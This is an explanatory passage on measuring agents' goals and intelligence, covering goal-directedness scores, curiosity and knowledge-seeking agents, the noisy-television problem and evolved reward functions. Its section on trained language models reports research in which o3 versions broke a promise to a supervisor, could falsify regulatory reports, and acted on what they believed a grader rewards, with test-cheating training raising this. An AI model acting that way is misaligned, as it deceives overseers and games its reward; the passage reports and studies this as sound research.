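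Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still stands, since the definition avoids it only by assuming that intelligent agents work hard for goals that are easy to state. That assumption suits a robot that opens safes better than a person with many conflicting wishes, who loses credit for every extra bit needed to describe them. The definition also credits the first robot with 30 bits even if its engineer typed in the code. Several goals can share the same best policy, so a high score doesn't guarantee that an evaluator could name the goal. Like universal intelligence, the definition isn't a practical test, because no one can search all the goals, beliefs and rival policies.

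### The mouse and the cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* defines *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, a measure of how well we can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming it has a goal. The measure is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. It measures how strongly a system pursues a goal, whereas inverse reinforcement learning is used to identify what the goal is.

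In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row, with cheese either on its left or right. The mouse can see where the cheese is, and then moves towards it or away from it. The candidate utility function U gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

1. For each level of success, find the most random policy that achieves it. With this utility function, the policy moves towards the cheese with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta})$, where β sets how strongly it favours the cheese.
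2. Choose the β whose policy best predicts the real mouse.
3. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction that gives every action the same probability.

The general formula, for an agent that makes a series of decisions D, is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi_m} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_D \Big(\log \pi_m(D \mid \text{what the agent sees}) - \log \tfrac{1}{|D|}\Big)\Big]$$

where $\pi_m$ is one of the model policies from the first step and |D| is the number of options at that decision. Accuracy is the average natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the mouse actually did, so a perfect prediction gets 0 and worse ones get negative numbers. For the mouse, a coin-toss prediction gets log(1/2), or −0.69.

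| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | Best β | Accuracy of the model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 100% | ∞ | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0% | −∞ | 0 | 0.69 |

Multiplying the utility by 2 doesn't change these scores, since the best β halves to compensate. Raw totals of internal reward lack this property.

The mouse in the last row always runs away from the cheese and still gets the top score for goal-directedness towards it, because avoiding it every time takes as much attention to the cheese as finding it. An evaluator cannot choose an objective from this score alone. The mouse may dislike cheese and be good at avoiding it, or it may want cheese and be as bad as possible at getting it. These are two of Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations, and the score is 0.69 on both. Giving the score a minus sign, as described earlier, would show that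 the mouse avoids the cheese, but the evaluator would still have to decide whether to call this a dislike or a blunder.

When an agent's utility function is unknown, the evaluator can score the agent against every function in a class and keep the highest score. To exclude functions that reward the agent's exact actions, the evaluator defines utility over some other variable, such as whether a mouse ends up with the cheese. In that example, there are in effect three candidate functions, in which the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or is indifferent.

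An experiment shows how the best-fitting goal can differ from the real one. In a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff along the top row, an agent earned +10 in a goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. The researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and, each time, measured the goal-directedness of a policy that was optimal for the new reward. Goal-directedness towards the real reward fell as the goal got easier, because more policies would have done well by chance. When the researchers measured it without specifying a utility function, it stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fitted a narrower goal, covering only those squares, better than the goal it had been optimised for.

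The choice of variables also strongly affects the score. Any agent that never acts at random looks fully goal-directed if the evaluator measures goals over the agent's own actions, and an agent devoted to something the evaluator didn't measure may look aimless. The researchers recommend treating a high score as evidence of goal-directedness and a low score as only weak evidence against it.

The measure can help an evaluator choose which objective to use for an internal score, but it does not supply that score or rate intelligence. Its upper limit depends on the number of decisions and options, not on their difficulty. A mouse that reliably makes 1,000 easy choices between left and right, each with one correct answer, can score 693, while a mouse that solves a single hard puzzle with two possible answers can score at most 0.69.

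### Measuring intelligence before goals

A different approach rates the agent's intelligence first and looks for its goal afterwards. It counts an agent as intelligent to the extent that the agent tends to achieve *convergent instrumental goals*, which are useful for almost any final goal. For example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and one whose goal is to make staples would both need energy, materials and knowledge. Making no staples would not count against the first machine's intelligence.

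The evaluator then compares agents that are equally intelligent by this standard and have the same internal design. Whatever still makes a difference to their behaviour may be their goals. In a simple design, the agent gives each state a value and always picks the action that leads to the highest expected value. The values have to be consistent with each other:

$$V(s) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, a\big]$$

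The value of a state s must equal the expected value of the next state, s′, after the best available action. This equation has no separate reward term.

Suppose an agent begins in a state called *start* and can move to *left* or *right*, where it stays for ever. If it values *left* at 3 and *right* at 7, it must value *start* at 7, the higher of the two. If an evaluator changes only *start*, to 5, the values become inconsistent, and in a larger world such inconsistency would lead to wasteful behaviour. But if the evaluator changes *right* to 1 and *start* to 3, the values are consistent and the agent goes left. The values of *left* and *right* can be set freely and determine the value of *start*, so they serve as the agent's final goal.

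This proposal is an attempt to measure intelligence itself, and it would rate a capable agent highly even if its aims were useless to everyone else. But behaviour alone isn't enough to apply it, because the evaluator has to know how the agent represents values before asking which of them are free. It also assumes that an agent's tendency to gather resources doesn't depend much on its goal. An agent that wants results immediately will neglect saving and research, and one that wants to die quickly will gather nothing, however well it plans. The definition also doesn't fit single-step tasks. A program that deliberately answers every question wrongly may understand all of them, but it has no opportunity to collect energy or materials. The proposal is still a sketch, without an agreed list of instrumental goals or a way to add them up.

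### Whether trained models pursue their reward

Developers train many large language models, the programs behind chatbots, by reinforcement learning, using an automatic process called the *grader* to score their answers. The grader's code can be read to find out what earns a good score, but the model need not aim for that score, because training strengthens whatever produced it. For example, an agent trained on game levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end learned to run right rather than to seek the coin.

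In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested models for *reward-seeking*, which means pursuing what they believe the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that cares about the grader behaves the same way as one that cares about the developers' wishes, so ordinary observation can't distinguish them. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed and checked whether their behaviour changed.

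They made two copies of a model and trained each further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that favours list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and users who prefer longer loops. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The measure is the difference between the copies:

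$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

R is how often the model's code contains a feature f, here list comprehensions. In the first term, the grader G prefers f and the rival authority D prefers the opposite. In the second term, their preferences are swapped. A model that ignores both has a gap of about 0, and one that always follows the grader's preference has a gap of 100 percentage points.

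Each part of this design addresses a problem the researchers had encountered. When they just stated the grader's preference in a prompt, models could recognise a test, and one chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. When the documents described only one authority, models guessed that the others agreed with it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required list comprehensions, decided that the leadership would want to comply, and used them.

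The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, trained to please users, graders and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader, but the result leaves some doubt about how to interpret small differences.

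They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a training run for capabilities, with no safety training. They used three coding style choices with no right answer and averaged the results over 14 sets of tasks. The gap in favour of the grader over the users, the leadership and EU law grew in each case from the early to the late versions. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

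Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it could not finish the task without it. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
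| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. Before reading any of the documents, the late version already broke its promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition, so the documents did not make an honest model dishonest. Instead, the belief that the grader rewards honesty lowered the rate. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

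Training a model to cheat on its tests also raised the gap. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models this way. On list comprehensions, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, notes that the difference between the two models matches Redwood's view of how thoroughly each had taken up cheating.

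In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, but a failed replication on one model can't show whether either was the cause.

*Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In this model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start.

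A made-up example shows why training in many environments can favour reasoning about the grader over habits that help in only one. Suppose that such a habit starts out 100 times as common as reasoning about the grader, and that each successful round of training multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.1. After 100 rounds in one environment, the habit is still 100 times as common because both have grown equally. If the 100 rounds are instead divided among ten environments, each with its own equally common habit, each habit grows for only 10 rounds. Reasoning about the grader grows in all 100 and ends up about 53 times as common as any one habit. Arguments of this kind have mostly been qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives researchers a way to test them by introducing a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common.

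Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values reward for its own sake or satisfies its grader to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding further modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several related motives that training could favour equally, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise.

An evaluator who takes the training reward to be a model's own objective is therefore guessing. For o3, the guess was better late in training than early. For Olmo 3, there is no sign that reinforcement learning improved it. Even late in training, o3 acted on what it believed the grader rewarded. When it used single quotation marks to please an imaginary grader, a score based on the real training reward would not have reflected that aim.

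The grader gap also measures whom a model tries to please, not how capable it is. A model that always uses the grader's favourite quotation marks has the largest possible gap, although choosing them takes no skill. To learn how intelligently the model pursues the grader's approval, the evaluator would have to make that approval hard to get.

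## Judging a curiosity-driven agent

The designer of a curiosity-driven agent writes its internal reward into the code, so an evaluator doesn't have to infer it. The food-collecting robot, which gets a point for each new place, is a simple example. Other designs reward surprise or learning, and the choice of formula can determine which of two agents gets the higher internal score.

### How designers reward curiosity

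The simplest method is to count visits. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in situation s, a common bonus is

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

The first visit is worth 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. *AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2017), a thesis that simulates relatives of AIXI, uses a version of the bonus directly in choosing actions. The agent picks the action a with the highest average reward so far plus $C\sqrt{\log T / N(a)}$, where T is its age in steps, N(a) is how often it has tried that action, and C sets the strength of the bonus. Because log T keeps growing, a neglected action slowly becomes attractive again, much as neglected actions did for the simulated bird that earned reward for actions it hadn't taken recently.

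Another method rewards surprise. The agent predicts what will follow each action, and its reward is the size of its mistake. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, use

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers summarising what the agent sees, $\hat\phi$ is the agent's prediction of that list, and η sets the scale. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) starts from a more general quantity, *surprisal*, −log p, where p is the probability the agent assigned to what it then saw. Squared error equals surprisal, up to scale and a constant, when the agent models its errors as following a bell curve of fixed width.

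*Information gain* rewards only what the agent learns from an observation e:

$$\mathrm{IG}(e) = \mathrm{Ent}\big(w\big) - \mathrm{Ent}\big(w(\cdot \mid e)\big)$$

The weights w are the probabilities the agent gives its hypotheses about the world before it sees e, and w(· | e) are its probabilities afterwards. Ent is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals log₂ n bits for n equally likely hypotheses.

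Suppose a robot knows that food is in one of four cupboards, each equally likely. The room also has a television that shows one of about a million equally likely pictures at each press of a button, and the robot knows that the pictures are random.

| Event | Visit bonus | Surprisal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a first cupboard and finds it empty | 1 | 0.42 bits | 0.42 bits |
| Opens a first cupboard and finds food | 1 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
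| Opens the same cupboard again | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Sees a new picture on the television | 1 | 20 bits | 0 |

Surprisal and information gain both reward the robot for exploring the cupboards. Nothing about the cupboards is random, so anything that surprises the robot also rules out some of its hypotheses. Only surprisal rewards it for watching the television, because each picture is very surprising but doesn't help predict the next one. Visit counts have the same weakness as surprisal if the robot counts every picture as a new situation.

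### Curiosity with and without a task

Pathak and colleagues train their agents on the sum of a curiosity reward and a task reward, and the task reward is zero most of the time. If it is always zero, the agent is trained to maximize only the curiosity reward.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes BayesExp, an ideal agent that alternates between the two aims. It usually maximises reward, as AIXI does. When the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold, which shrinks as the agent ages, it seeks only information for a while. Its average shortfall from the best possible reward tends to zero over time. AIXI lacks this guarantee, because it can settle on a mediocre policy for ever once it no longer expects exploring to increase its reward. AIXI still has the highest universal intelligence, which also counts the early steps, when exploring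 reduces reward. *AIXIjs* warns that in an uncertain world with traps, an agent that explores enough to have such a guarantee will eventually fall into a trap.

When an agent has a task as well as curiosity, the designer can still judge it by the external score. The designer runs the agent with and without its curiosity, and the difference in task reward shows how much the curiosity helped.

When a curiosity-driven agent is rewarded for surprise, a worse learner can earn more reward, so the internal score is a poor measure of intelligence, even though it may seem the natural measure when training includes no task reward. Suppose a lamp alternates between red and green. One robot spots the pattern after ten flashes and is never surprised again. Another never spots it and gives each colour a probability of one half, so it earns 1 bit per flash. After 1,000 flashes, the second robot has 1,000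 bits and the first has about 10, so an evaluator who adds up surprise would rank the worse learner higher.

Information gain works better here. Without discounting, the gains over a lifetime add up to the agent's starting uncertainty minus its final uncertainty, so the slow robot gets nothing for its thousandth flash. If the agent ends up less uncertain than it began, dividing this total by its starting uncertainty gives a score between 0 and 1. But the score depends on the hypotheses the designer supplied. A robot that is uncertain only about which of four cupboards holds the food can score 1.00 by finding it in the first one it opens, while a robot that starts out knowing nothing about the whole building may learn far more and score 0.60.

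### Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Laurent Orseau (2011) objects that AIXI is not fully autonomous because some teacher has to define its rewards. He proposes the *knowledge-seeking agent* as "a new model of intelligence" whose only goal is to explore its world optimally. In an article of the same name, Orseau (2014) adds that dependence on a teacher arguably leaves AIXI incomplete as a definition of a generally intelligent agent.

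A knowledge-seeking agent learns and plans in the same way as AIXI but has a different utility function. If ξ(e) is the overall probability that the agent gave to its latest input e, there are three versions:

- The Shannon agent's utility is −log ξ(e), which is surprisal.
- The Square agent's utility is −ξ(e), which also favours improbable inputs but can never exceed 0.
- The Kullback-Leibler (KL) agent's utility is its information gain.

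Such an agent can do extremely well by its own standard. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that Shannon and KL knowledge-seeking agents are both strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment, meaning that the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best possible value, measured in its own utility, shrinks to zero. AIXI has no such guarantee for reward. Orseau explains why in a MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). A reward maximiser has to choose between using what it knows and looking for something better, but a knowledge seeker doesn't face this choice because, for it, "exploration is exploitation".

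Orseau adds that a knowledge seeker would see no value in a trap where every observation is the same, whereas a prediction seeker might jump in.

An ideal explorer's optimality is limited evidence that it is intelligent. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to any continuous utility function, with Orseau's agents as special cases, and prove that an optimal policy exists for each. An agent can therefore be optimal even for a very dull utility function. The better argument for the knowledge seeker's intelligence is that its utility is hard to obtain without learning how the world works.

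### Which curious agents score zero

These agents score very differently on universal intelligence. Under Alexander and Hutter's symmetric version, an agent scores exactly 0 if its behaviour stays the same when every reward in its history changes sign. Many curious agents meet this condition. A robot that counts visits never uses the evaluator's reward, and neither does a program that predicts the next picture on a screen, even if the picture includes a running score. Reversing the rewards in Alexander and Hutter's sense doesn't change the observations, so the program would see the same digits and act the same way.

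Orseau's agents are less straightforward because each input e consists of an observation o and a reward r, and the agent tries to learn about both. It does not seek reward, but it may visit a place just to find out how much reward is there, so reward influences its behaviour.

It can still score 0. Let s be a history and $\bar s$ the same history with the signs of the rewards reversed. Suppose the agent starts by giving every environment the same probability as its dual, in which all the rewards have the opposite sign. Then whatever it expects after s, it expects the mirror image after $\bar s$:

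$$\xi(o, -r \mid \bar s, a) = \xi(o, r \mid s, a)$$

All three utilities depend only on probabilities. Relabelling +1 as −1 changes neither how surprising an input is nor how much uncertainty it removes. Each action therefore has the same expected utility after $s$ as after $\bar s$, so the agent chooses the same action in both cases, provided it breaks ties the same way. The agent is its own dual, so its score is 0.

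A curiosity-driven agent's score depends on its starting probabilities. Suppose its internal reward is the squared error of its predictions of the reward from the environment. If it begins by expecting 0, a reward of 1 and a punishment of −1 each produce a squared error of 1. If it begins by expecting 1, the reward produces no error and the punishment produces a squared error of 4. In the second case, the agent gets more internal reward from punishment, at least until it learns to expect it, and could well end up with a negative score.

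| Curious agent | Same behaviour when rewards change sign? | Symmetric universal score |
|---|---|---|
| Counts visits to places | Yes | 0 |
| Predicts pictures only | Yes | 0 |
| Predicts reward too, expecting neither sign more than the other | Yes | 0 |
| Predicts reward too, expecting it to be positive | Generally not | Not settled by the theorem |
| Has a task reward as well as curiosity | Generally not | Not settled by the theorem |

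The condition for scoring 0 thus covers more than agents that ignore reward. An agent that rushes towards anything that sharply changes its reward, up or down, scores 0 even though it pays close attention to reward. A robot that never moves also scores 0, so a symmetric universal score cannot distinguish it from an ideal explorer.

### The gridworld comparison

Aslanides and colleagues put knowledge seekers and a reward maximiser in the same maze, a 10 × 10 grid with one hidden dispenser. The dispenser gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 on each step an agent spends there. The reward is −1 for walking over an empty tile and −10 for bumping into a wall. Each agent can see only whether the four neighbouring tiles are walls, and it plans six steps ahead.

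The researchers gave the agents one of two models of the world. With the *location model*, an agent knows the layout of the maze and has to find out only where the dispenser is. With the *map-learning model*, it has to discover the layout too. The reward maximiser, a small-scale version of AIXI, was scored on average reward and the knowledge seekers on the percentage of reachable tiles they had visited. *AIXIjs* reports these averages for the knowledge seekers after 200 steps, over 50 runs:

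| Agent | Explored, location model | Explored, map-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 77.2% | 98.8% |
| Square | 66.2% | 86.9% |
| Shannon | 65.9% | 72.7% |

The KL agent explored the most with either model. In one run with the map-learning model, it found the dispenser early, ignored it, and went on to discover over 90% of the maze. According to the thesis, the Shannon agent did poorly with this model because of the planner, which has to be given the highest utility an agent could get. Surprisal has no upper limit, so the programmer had to guess.

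None of these agents maximises the percentage of the maze it explores, as the location model shows. Once the KL agent is certain where the dispenser is, it has no uncertainty left to remove, so every action is equally worthless to it and it moves at random. It has then gained all the utility it can, yet on average it has visited only 77% of the maze. The Square and Shannon agents stay on the dispenser because the only thing they still can't predict is whether it will dispense a reward on a given step. That unpredictability gives the Shannon agent about 0.81 bits of surprisal per step, forever. Both agents stop exploring but continue to gain utility. An evaluator who reads the percentages as internal scores would therefore underrate all three agents.

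Staying on the dispenser also earns about 75 units of reward per step. When Aslanides compared average reward under the location model, the Square and Shannon agents both did much better than the reward maximiser. Aslanides doesn't explain the size of this gap, having expected the reward maximiser to do at least as well as any other agent with the same model. Giving the reward maximiser's planner more than three times as many simulations didn't help.

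The Square and Shannon agents, which have no interest in reward, got a higher external score than the agent that pursues only reward, because the maze's only source of randomness was also its only source of reward. Suppose the dispenser took away 100 instead of giving it, and the agents' models allowed for that. A reward maximiser would leave, but the Square and Shannon agents would find the dispenser just as unpredictable and would stay there, losing about 75 per step.

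### Games played without a score

In 2017, Pathak and colleagues trained curious neural networks on two video games. In the three-dimensional game VizDoom, an agent had to find a vest somewhere in nine connected rooms and received a reward of 1 only when it reached the vest. The best route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps, so an agent that moves at random rarely gets any reward to learn from. Curiosity was crucial for finding the vest when it was far away. Even with no task reward, the agent learned to walk along corridors instead of bumping into walls. In Super Mario Bros., where a long jump can require choosing the same action up to 12 times in a row, an agent trained on curiosity alone crossed a significant part of the first level.

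Burda and colleagues extended the approach in 2018 to 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents never received the game score, which the researchers used only to evaluate them afterwards. The researchers also removed the signal that a game has ended, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, for instance, an agent that gets 1 point for every moment it stays alive will get a high score.

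Curious agents that predicted from features trained to capture the effects of their own actions beat a random agent in 36 of the 48 Atari games (75%). Those that used features from an untrained, random network did so in 70%. In a few games, the curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score itself.

In Breakout, the player scores points by bouncing a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. As more bricks go missing, the pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict, so a curiosity-driven agent keeps knocking them out and collects points as a by-product. It also avoids losing its last life, because that brings back the full wall, which it has seen many times and can predict.

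Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at leading players through new situations, which would explain why curious agents so often score well. But in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random. Either the score had little to do with exploring or the agents explored inefficiently, and the game scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

An external score for a curious agent therefore measures both how well it explores and how much exploring helps with the task. These agents also meet the condition for a universal score of 0, although they beat random play in 36 games. The score of 0 depends on every game having a dual that carries equal weight, but Breakout, for example, has no commercial dual that deducts points for breaking bricks.

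### The noisy television

Random noise is the best-known problem with rewarding surprise. Pathak and colleagues use Jürgen Schmidhuber's example of an agent watching white noise on a television. The agent can never predict the next picture, so it keeps getting rewarded for watching. Leaves moving in a breeze have the same effect.

Their remedy is to choose the features φ carefully. They train a network to infer from two successive views which action the agent took in between. Tracking leaves doesn't help with this, because they neither respond to the agent nor affect it, so the leaves drop out of the prediction and no longer earn reward.

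This remedy fails when the agent has a remote control. If pressing a button brings up a random picture, the picture is evidence that the agent pressed it, so representing the screen helps the network infer the agent's action. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent that controls a source of randomness can reward itself without making progress. They demonstrate the problem in a three-dimensional maze containing a television that the agent can operate.

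Suppose each new place in the robot's building is worth 5 bits of surprisal, and each press of the button is worth 20. A robot that explores 95 places collects 475 bits. A robot that presses the button 1,000 times collects 20,000 bits, but it sees only one room and brings back no food. The second robot's internal score is about 42 times as high because rooms become familiar and noise never does. Its external score falls because it can't come across anything useful while it is at the television.

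This differs from Ring and Orseau's hypothetical delusion box because nothing interferes with the robot's inputs or its reward counter. The television really is unpredictable and the robot is maximising the quantity in its code, so an evaluator can't dismiss the result as tampering.

An internal score based on information gain would not reward the agent that watches the television. Aslanides placed a noisy tile next to the starting point of a maze. The Square and Shannon agents, which are rewarded for surprise, stayed to watch it, while the KL agent, which is rewarded for information gain, explored normally. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) had already shown that the KL agent does not treat noise as information. The problem therefore comes from using surprise as a stand-in for learning.

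Information gain takes a lot of computation. In *AIXIjs*, the KL agent's planning time grows with the square of the number of hypotheses, while the reward maximiser's grows linearly. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress in their setting, which is one reason they used prediction error.

### A new task after free exploration

People usually defend curiosity by pointing to what it makes possible later. A child who has played all over a house can find the torch when the lights go out. This suggests testing a curious agent by first letting it explore with no task, then giving it one and measuring how quickly it learns.

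If T is the number of attempts an agent needs to reach a set standard on the new task, the benefit of exploring is

$$\text{saving} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{after exploring}}}{T_{\text{fresh}}}$$

T_fresh comes from an identical agent that has not explored, so the saving excludes what the learning program could do without exploration. A saving of 0 means exploring didn't help, and a negative saving means it left the agent with habits that hindered it. Comparison with a third copy that wandered at random for the same length of time shows whether curiosity was better than aimless movement.

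Suppose three copies of the robot spend an afternoon in a building. One explores, one wanders, and one watches television. The engineer then rewards them for fetching whichever tool she names. A fresh robot needs 200 attempts to learn to do this reliably. The robot that explored needs 40, the one that wandered needs 100, and the one that watched television needs 200.

| How the robot spent the afternoon | Food brought back | Surprisal collected | Saving on the new task |
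|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 2 items | 475 bits | 0.80 |
| Wandering at random | 1 item | 200 bits | 0.50 |
| Watching television | None | 20,000 bits | 0 |

The explorer and the wanderer bring back nearly the same amount of food, and the television watcher has a far higher surprisal than either. Of these measures, only the saving reflects what each robot learned about the building.

Some evidence suggests that free exploration speeds up later learning. Pathak and colleagues found that a Mario agent that had explored the first level explored later levels much faster than one starting from scratch. In VizDoom, the agent's habit of walking sensibly along corridors carried over to a new map with different wall textures. The Mario result concerns new places more than new goals, since the agent was still exploring. Burda and colleagues cite earlier work that comes closer to the test, because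 its agents trained on curiosity alone and then learned a new task in a new environment much faster.

The saving is still an external score, because the evaluator chooses the tasks and the standard. A map of the building, for example, is valuable if the robot is tested on fetching tools but not if it is tested on chess. But the agent doesn't know the task while it explores, so it can't prepare for that task alone. If the evaluator draws many tasks at random from a wide range, the test recovers some of the variety of goals in universal intelligence that a fixed internal reward lacks.

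The engineer has to replace the robot's internal reward to run the second stage, so the saving measures the learning program and the knowledge it has acquired, not the whole robot.

The test may favour a different kind of agent from the one that universal intelligence ranks highest. Aslanides and colleagues found that their reward maximiser largely stopped exploring after about 150 steps. That is sensible if the rewards stay the same, but it leaves the agent poorly prepared for a task that depends on the rest of the maze. The KL agent had by then ignored a good dispenser to keep exploring. According to Orseau and colleagues, it also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. An agent needs that kind of knowledge when someone else is about to choose its goal.

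## Judging an evolved agent

Squirrels evolved hunger because those that felt it left more offspring, but a squirrel can feel hungry without caring about offspring. An evaluator could therefore score the squirrel on its fitness or on how well it keeps hunger away. Both are hard to measure in a living animal but easier in a simulation, where researchers choose the fitness function and can read each agent's internal reward.

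### The boxes experiment

In 2010, Singh and colleagues simulated a learning agent on a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. Two of the grid's corners each held a box. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the box stayed half-open for one step, and the agent could eat only during that step. The box then opened fully and the food escaped. On each later step, an open box had a 10% chance of closing with new food inside. Each meal added 1 to the agent's fitness.

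The boxes stayed in the same corners throughout an agent's life, but those corners varied from one life to the next. An inherited reward could therefore make every agent value boxes, but each agent had to use Q-learning to find its own route to them.

The researchers compared 54,000 internal reward functions. Each one gave a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and box states, such as being hungry with one box half-open. For each function, they averaged how much food agents ate across 200 sampled environments. The function with the highest average approximates the optimal reward function defined earlier, with food eaten as the objective.

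The comparison had two conditions. In the first, agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the second, agents lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. The second condition imitates, in an extreme form, a childhood in which an animal can play but can't yet do anything that raises its fitness.

The table compares the best reward in each condition with the best *fitness-based* reward, which depends only on whether the agent has just eaten.

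| Agent's situation | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: fitness-based | Food in second half: best | Food in second half: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
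| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best reward led to more food than the best fitness-based reward in both conditions. When food was available throughout, the best reward gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box, before it had eaten anything. When food came late, the reward for opening a box was negative, but −0.01 instead of −0.05 is enough of a difference for a learner that compares its options to prefer opening boxes.

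While the boxes are empty, the fitness-based reward is −0.01 on every step, whatever the agent does. With these agents' discount factor of 0.99, every action ends up with a value of −0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = −1, so the agent has no reason to prefer opening boxes to walking into walls.

The best reward is also higher for eating when both boxes are open. An open box takes 10 steps on average to close, and the walk to the other box is usually shorter than that, so an agent eats more by running back and forth than by waiting. Agents with the best reward learned to do this, while those with the best fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box until it closed.

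### What fitness leaves out

When food comes late, every agent has a fitness of 0 at step 10,000, even though some have already learned to open boxes, which will later get them food. Singh and colleagues (2009) report that agents with the best reward ate at a nearly constant rate from the moment food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward started slowly and sped up, because they still had to discover that opening boxes leads to food.

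Comparing raw internal totals would be even more misleading than the tie. By step 10,000, an agent with the fitness-based reward collects exactly −0.01 × 10,000 = −100, while an agent with the best reward collects about −460 if it has a box half-open on one step in ten. The second agent has learned to open boxes, but its total is lower because its reward function contains larger penalties. Measuring each agent's share of the gap between random and best possible behaviour avoids this mistake. The box-opener gets a positive share, and the other agent's share is undefined (0/0) because its reward has been constant.

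To find out what the agents have learned by then, an evaluator can copy them, put food in the copies' boxes, and count meals over the next few hundred steps. This count is still a fitness score, but it is taken where the agents have a chance to eat.

Some of the other rewards in the experiment also produced agents that overdid a useful behavior. These agents kept both boxes open more often than agents under the best reward did, but they didn't take the time to eat after opening one. They would do very well on an internal score that counted open boxes and worse on fitness.

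The same thing happened in the earlier experiment with hunger and thirst. Some rewards kept agents free of thirst far more of the time than the best reward did, but those agents drank so much that they ate too little. An evaluator who saw that successful agents drink and used drinking as a stand-in for fitness would give the highest scores to agents that drank too much.

### Rewards from an evolutionary search

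The 2010 paper's second experiment used the forgetful bird described earlier, with each worm counting as a unit of fitness. The bird whose reward matched fitness exactly again had the lowest fitness, below even a bird that moved at random.

Singh and colleagues relate this to an argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. If an agent fully understood how its world works, the best utility function for its fitness would be its expected number of descendants. Without that understanding, it does better if it also values things like eating and sex for themselves. On this account, valuing food differs from valuing play only in degree, because both only predict reproductive success, and food predicts it more directly.

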